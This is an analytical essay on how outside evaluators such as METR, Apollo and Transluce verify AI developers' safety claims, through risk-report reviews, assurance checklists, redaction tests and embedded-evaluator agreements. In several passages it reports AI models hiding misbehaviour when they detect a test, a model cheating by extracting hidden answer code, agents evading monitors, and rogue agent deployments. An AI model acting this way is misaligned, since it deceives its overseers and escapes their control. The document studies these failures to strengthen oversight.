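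Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports better evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo, which tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through its tasks. Removing the model's remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

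The effect on the concealment milestone is easy to calculate. If the model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, conceals at rate *x* in those runs and at rate *y* in the others, then

*measured rate = a × x + (1 − a) × y*

Suppose the model recognises 70% of the runs as tests, and conceals in 0.3% of those runs and 2.3% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.9%, so the developer has met its milestone. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could be 2.3%. The developer would believe the 0.9% figure, and a verifier would confirm it no matter how many times they reran the test.

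Access to a model's activations can partly reveal whether it recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers reading the activations of each of six models could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, though imperfectly. Apollo notes that Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of this awareness more often in the model's activations (6.5%) than in its written reasoning (0.8%). When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals, some kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access too. Apollo has an interest in wider access because developers use Apollo to test their models, but a verifier who can see only outputs couldn't repeat these experiments. Even with white-box access, nobody can be sure that a model with the signals suppressed behaves as it would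 in ordinary use.

The other approach is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues imitated the environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by studying the requests it sends. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. Some of that may be unavoidable, because a model has good reason to suspect a test when given a task that nobody would yet give it in real use. The researchers concede that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

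Sometimes a tester does not reach a conclusion. Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a system card passage that Ivanov quotes.

Poor experimental design can also mislead both sides. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK institute found that many tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) lacked hypotheses and control conditions. If a test doesn't measure what its name suggests, the verifier can reproduce the result exactly and still misinterpret it.

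METR had the same kind of trouble when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, even with access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

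| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had no correct figure to hand over, and the remedy would be longer tasks that are harder to cheat on. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared.

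METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR said, it might become *more* worried, since they could have learned to evade detection. Meeting the concealment milestone, a fall in measured concealment from 4% to under 1%, could likewise mean that the model had become more honest or better at fooling the grader. METR thought that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't settle such a question, which would take deep access to internal systems. Deep access would help, but the research on evaluation awareness suggests that it might not be enough.

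When a verifier can't confirm a claim, it should say whether the developer is withholding the answer or doesn't know it either. The developer knows, or can look up, how many test runs it discarded, so a verifier that can't find out lacks access. Perhaps no one knows whether the model conceals more failures when it doesn't suspect a test, and only better research can change that. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

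A developer has a reason to blame immature science when the real obstacle is that it won't give a verifier access, because immature science sounds better. To make this harder, Apollo proposes that external evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's internal evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the external evaluators don't need it. If the verifier still couldn't tell how the model behaves outside tests, the developer's own evaluators probably couldn't either, and the developer should say so when it announces the milestone.

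## What does an outside review of an unredacted risk report establish?

According to METR's *Updates*, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For each review, its staff read material that the public couldn't see, then said publicly how far they agreed with Anthropic. A verifier learns much less from reading a full report than it would from access to the logs or the model, but sharing the report places little burden on the developer.

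The first review was a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

### How the first review worked

METR spent about ten weeks on its review. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report that showed both the text Anthropic planned to redact and the wording that would replace it. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also gave the team an internal team's critique of the report, sample data from its earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. The test data and the threshold evidence were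 especially useful because Anthropic had produced them before it knew what METR would ask.

METR then sent Anthropic the assurance checklist, a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. After receiving the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

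METR also asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute
- whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

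The question about training pressure exposed an error. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR knew what to ask but would have struggled to find this evidence alone. It relied on Anthropic to search for the evidence and to report a result that weakened Anthropic's own case.

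METR did little hands-on testing for the review. It considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect.

METR graded its objections by severity. A *minor* issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A *significant* issue cast real doubt on a claim but didn't change the conclusion, and a *critical* issue was likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant. The drop is only a rough measure of what Anthropic fixed, because METR raised some new issues and Anthropic addressed some old ones in conversation.

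Two of the three remaining significant issues concerned hidden misbehaviour. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test or keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be a complex task, and that training could have made either one a habit that left no trace in the written reasoning. An expert could have raised most of this objection from the public report alone, though METR's private knowledge of the training pressure made it stronger. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. That difficulty probably depends on Anthropic's own precautions.

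### The assurance checklist

METR introduced the checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It was meant to cover facts that could make a test result misleading but that an outside tester cannot practically observe. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

The version that METR sent to Anthropic asked the company to confirm the following assumptions, with a brief explanation for each answer.

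- Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently weaken its abilities in autonomous work or AI research.
- The model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about and that would substantially affect its dangerous capabilities. METR's examples included learning during use and a scratchpad shared between many copies.
- The model did not do an especially large amount of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, where it could reason unseen.
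- Anthropic knew of no reason why the chain of thought would look misleadingly clear or innocent. In particular, it had not altered or summarised the reasoning, trained it to win human approval, or penalised it for mentioning deception and similar misbehaviour. Nor had it found the reasoning less legible or less faithful than that of other models.
- Nobody had seen the model play dumb or try to distort its test results at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
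- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the model's test results would mislead.
- METR had enough access and information to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally, including access to the raw reasoning.
- The model had no abilities that depended on tools, settings or techniques that Anthropic hadn't shared.
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

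A developer that completes the checklist attests to its answers, so it must either disclose a problem it might otherwise have kept quiet about or make a false statement to a named party. METR also asked Anthropic to share the answers with its employees, many of whom could then recognize a false one.

Some of the wording lets a developer truthfully say that it "knows of no reason" for concern even if it has never looked for one. METR addressed this in the item about playing dumb by also asking about the monitoring, but most of the other items have no such safeguard. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure suggests that this is a practical problem.

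METR couldn't tell the public which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. A careful reader can infer that at least one needed qualification, because METR mentions elsewhere in the review that training had put some limited pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic later published information about that pressure in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could probably have published more of its answers, or at least a yes or no to each question, without much harm.

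One interview was also a very weak check on the answers. Suppose one answer is false, and one in ten of the relevant employees knows this and would tell METR. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of exposing the false answer, and interviewing 20 would have an 88% chance. But people who answer an open call aren't a random sample, and those who know something awkward may be less willing to volunteer.

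### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions as well as its argument. METR applied four tests:

- *Scope:* what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much of it?
- *Justification:* do the developer's public reasons really apply to the text it removed?
- *Balance:* do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
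- *Materiality:* does any of the removed text bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR thought the pilot report's redactions were small and justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about the differences between its models. Anthropic then disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of effective compute, so readers at least learned what kind of evidence they were missing.

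METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. The marks show readers which arguments rest on text they can't see. Without them, a deletion could change the meaning of the remaining text without readers noticing. Suppose the developer in the concealment example writes that the model concealed failures in 0.9% of runs, "excluding runs that the grader could not score", and then deletes the quoted words without marking the gap. The sentence would still look complete, and readers wouldn't know that some runs had been excluded. If a reviewer has confirmed that the developer marked every deletion, readers can assume that nothing was cut from the unmarked text.

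The tests worked in much the same way on the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, accepted all five with minor objections. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR noted that one of those contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

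A bigger weakness is that the four tests apply only to text that a developer writes into a report and then redacts. Anthropic gave METR facts in private correspondence that never appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether they should have. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but the section had no redactions for METR to comment on. A developer could pass all four tests by writing a thin report and keeping the evidence in a private supplement.

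### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In March METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was less persuaded by Anthropic's reasoning. METR was "uncertain" about one of the four general claims supporting the conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It knew of clear misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and it suspected that the model could tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR's confidence in the conclusion rested partly on public evidence, since people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

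METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions during this review and labelled some of its objections "Issue resolved by private correspondence". One objection was that Anthropic should check whether the model writes out its reasoning when it decides to cheat on an impossible task. METR withdrew it after Anthropic replied that the model generally does. In that case, readers can at least see what Anthropic told METR. For another objection, METR reported only that Anthropic had explained why the model had become less likely to refuse to help with AI safety research. Readers can tell from the label that METR was satisfied, but they can't judge whether it should have been.

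The correspondence also revealed flaws in Anthropic's work. Anthropic's scan of the model's training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check found nothing more worrying there. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than it had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. I think METR was right, because even an error that exaggerates the danger is evidence of how carefully Anthropic checked its work.

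Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so outsiders can see what the process changed.

The May review was harsher. It concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

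METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The lowest answer in Anthropic's employee survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as sixteen who each put it at 45%. Anthropic had told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and it introduced the question with a line about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It then followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Based on its own earlier research, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

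METR also found a mistake in the count. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had at first said that it might, but Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In correspondence with METR, however, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly given a negative answer. METR had repeated the mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones.

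METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report. This was the most important finding of the review, and a reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed it. METR's grading of the issues would not have revealed it either, because METR called an issue "critical" only if the issue made it disagree with the conclusion. Since evidence from outside the report supported the conclusion, none of the flaws in the argument met that standard.

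METR also objected that ruling out *full* automation wasn't enough, because AI systems could greatly speed up AI research while people still chose its overall direction. This concern later became the subject of METR's most detailed work on Anthropic.

### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in two parts, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They had less information than METR had a year earlier, although the models were far more capable. They disclosed this at the top of the review, published on 20 October. Readers need a statement like that before they can give any review much weight.

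For the other part, published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

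METR published a broader study the same day on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

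Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work", ETV Bharat reported. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would add to the risks that METR was worried about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His argument is reasonable for methods that competitors could copy, but the redactions leave the public least able to check the most important evidence.

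In the 2025 review, the material redactions were an estimate of effective compute and some details about one model. In March 2026, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. By November, most of the best evidence was secret, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers in 2025 had to trust that METR had seen an estimate and reported its relevance honestly. By November, they had to trust METR much more, because they also relied on its judgement about ambiguous evidence they couldn't see.

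METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. An outsider who sees a favourable SecureBio review therefore needs to know how many others it has written. If nobody will say, the outsider cannot rule out that Anthropic refused permission to publish unfavourable ones.

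### When must Anthropic seek a review?

According to thezvi's summary, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. That wording describes an aim and doesn't, on its own, specify what would make a review compulsory. Anthropic has since amended the policy, and its August 2026 report lists changes to the scope of redaction and to how it governs and reviews its risk reports.

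Heavy redaction would be a sensible trigger for a compulsory review, because the public gains more from an outside reader when the developer hides more of the evidence. The rule would need to count evidence left out of the report as well as text blacked out, or the developer could avoid a review by writing less. It would also need to limit what the developer can remove from the review before the public sees it.

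### What a determined developer could get past

Anthropic's power over what METR could publish has varied as much as METR's access.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Full report, internal papers, written and spoken answers, one interview to check the checklist | Publication review under a nondisclosure agreement; no changes |
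| March 2026, Opus 4.6 report | Full report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026, automated R&D | Private supplement, correspondence, material from the March review | Redaction and veto; Anthropic used neither |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto; Anthropic used neither |
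| 5 November 2026, automated R&D | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of any non-public information |

A publication veto is less damaging if outsiders know that a review is under way. In March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, outsiders could have treated the silence much like a refusal to confirm. METR said in both reviews that it wanted to move to an arrangement without a general veto. UA.News reports that Anthropic has since given up its veto over the METR staff who work inside the company.

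The reviews can also arrive too late to help with decisions about new models. METR's May review excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. In its November review, METR reached a verdict on the models of 15 July nearly four months after that date. By then, it had already published an evaluation of the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

The most serious weakness is that the developer chooses most of the evidence. For the concealment milestone, a reviewer with the full report would quickly notice if the developer had counted concealments as a share of all runs instead of failed ones, and would ask about it. The reviewer would probably also ask how many times the developer had run the test. If the developer had run it ten times and answered "once", the reviewer couldn't detect the false answer without the logs or an employee willing to talk.

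This makes a review much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of true claims, catches 80% of false ones when the fault is visible in the full report, and catches 10% of false ones when the developer has hidden the fault. If the faults are always visible, a confirmation raises an outsider's belief from 60% to 88%, as in the earlier example. If half of them are hidden, it raises belief to 72%, and if all of them are hidden, to only 61%.

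Anthropic does not seem to have tried to deceive METR. It volunteered the flaws in its experiments, corrected its answer about training pressure, and disclosed the missing survey response. But if Anthropic had been less candid, METR would have had few ways to find out. Better evidence was sometimes available. METR worried that Anthropic might have pressured the five employees who gave the more alarming survey answers. It saw no sign of this, but it had received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic had held those conversations by direct message, so METR could have asked to read the messages.

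## What do evaluators working inside the company add?

A reviewer who reads a finished risk report sees the evidence the developer chose to include. An *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works within the developer's premises or systems for a period, may also find evidence the developer left out. In the last example, confirmation from a reviewer who caught only 10% of well-hidden faults could raise an outsider's belief from 60% to 61%. If working inside the company raised the catch rate to 60%, confirmation would raise that belief to 78%. Whether real evaluators can do that well depends on which records they can open, whom they can talk to, and what they can publish afterwards. Developers and evaluators spent much of 2026 negotiating these terms.

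### A trial with four companies

In a pilot assessment, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

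METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR described this as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

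Any company could also leave the pilot silently until it first approved the release of non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before it had this approval, so a company could apparently read the findings and then withdraw. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. If one did, METR's conclusions cover only the companies that were willing to stay.

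METR was frank about what else it had held back. Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls.

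Few verifiers publish an account like this, which helps readers judge how far to rely on the report. Readers can put a fair amount of weight on the general conclusion, since METR said it had noted any redaction important to that conclusion, but very little on the absence of criticism of a particular company. An industry-wide report that avoids comparisons would provide almost no evidence of whether the hypothetical developer had met its concealment milestone.

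The access did make METR more confident. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It also argued that, for misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at its release. This is especially true for claims about monitoring, because a monitor's coverage depends on how the company runs all its systems and can change between releases.

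### The September pledges

In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies place outside evaluators inside their laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

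Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made the case for such access. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argued that this was too late, because some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A test of the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argued that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a tester who sees only the finished model is poorly placed to deal with evaluation awareness.

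Training records can also show whether a good test result means what it seems to mean. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* recounts an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI risks. If a test checks whether a model resists being shut down, an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

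The companies were less generous in negotiations than in their public pledges. A Reuters story carried by CNA on 15 October reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One source said the main sticking point was information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property but that an evaluator needs to judge the risk. The amount of computing used in training is an example, and METR's first review of Anthropic had run into that problem.

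### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on the same day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, Anthropic's staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information, and details of the models' architecture.

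Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. If METR complains about a redaction, outsiders will know that important evidence is missing.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

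Anthropic itself says that an outside evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. A first-tier evaluator lacks that freedom, so readers of an outside evaluation need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

The three exclusions are all defensible, but each leaves METR unable to check some claims. Without customer data, METR can't check how often a model conceals failures from real users, whom the milestone is meant to protect. If lawyers ran an incident investigation, much of it could be excluded as privileged. Without architecture details, METR may still have to accept Anthropic's word on the assurance checklist's item about unseen computation, because the answer depends partly on how the model is built.

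It is also not yet clear how narrow the redaction categories are in practice. METR's November study of Anthropic's research, published three weeks after the announcement, was heavily redacted. This shows that a developer with no veto can still leave readers with a conclusion and very little evidence for it.

Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR works under an agreement with the company it examines and doesn't have the legal powers of a bank examiner.

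### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had already tried a more restricted version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. On site, they were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to a later Reuters story on CNA.

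They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. Both companies have strong security teams, yet one or two outsiders needed only three weeks to find problems that each company had apparently missed. A reviewer could hardly have found these problems by reading a risk report, because a developer can't describe weaknesses it doesn't know about.

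A list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many remain, but two evaluators could estimate that number by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds six, the second finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second has then found half of the first evaluator's six. If the second also found half of all the vulnerabilities, there are about ten in total. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both evaluators tend to find the easy ones. Even so, the public would learn more from this estimate than from the word "several", and it wouldn't help attackers.

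The public learned little from the pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

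OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They said they had not verified this new safety-progress claim. A return visit of a few days to try the same attacks again would have been an easy way to check the fixes. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so their work does not directly support OpenAI's statement in November that it monitors most of its deployments.

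### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement covers a different subject, and the terms differ a good deal.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). The team will study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information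 if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote quoted by thezvi that the scope is "less expansive" than that. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

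**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. This assessment has the most fully published terms, which appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete findings.

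**Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to checking a claim for the public.

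| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Interviews | Redaction and veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers | Most capable internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information on use, monitoring and progress | One-month assessment window, February to March | No general right to interview staff announced | Developer approves each non-public disclosure and can leave silently before doing so; no veto over the report |
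| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Announced in October; no end date announced | Staff can talk to METR as to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Redaction in predefined categories, which METR can criticise; no veto |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood pilot | Internal code and documentation for agent monitoring | Three weeks, July to August | Some technical staff | Broad public summary only; evaluators can't independently disclose redactions |
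| OpenAI and Apollo | Models, code, data and records for four agreed claims | Four months | Authorised staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Redaction of confidential evidence, whose effect Apollo can explain; not for unfavourable findings as such |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from December | Researchers who can provide context | Redaction of non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
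| OpenAI and METR, first phase | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | No length announced | None announced | OpenAI redacts confidential information before publication |

The restriction on Transluce matters more than the ordinary redactions because anyone can test a released model to some extent, but only an embedded evaluator can test one that never leaves the company. If Transluce found that an internal model concealed 3% of its failures when OpenAI had claimed less than 1%, it could tell only OpenAI and the committee. The committee may act on such a finding, but the published report would include results only for released models.

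Apollo faces a different difficulty with its claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because it will check only agreed periods. If those periods cover three months of the past year, an attempt made at a random time has a one in four chance of falling within them. The chance is lower if OpenAI suggested months that it knew were quiet. To rule this out, Apollo could choose the periods itself once OpenAI can no longer change the records, and say in its report that it did so.

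### What an employee says

Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee mentions to an evaluator that the team ran the concealment test ten times before it passed. If the evaluator finds the ten runs in the logs, Apollo can publish that. If not, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that it refused, but perhaps not about the runs.

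There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees can misremember or pass on rumours, and a company can reasonably object when an evaluator publishes hearsay as a finding. An attestation also turns a casual remark into a statement that OpenAI must stand behind. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody logged, which are the facts evaluators most need to learn from staff.

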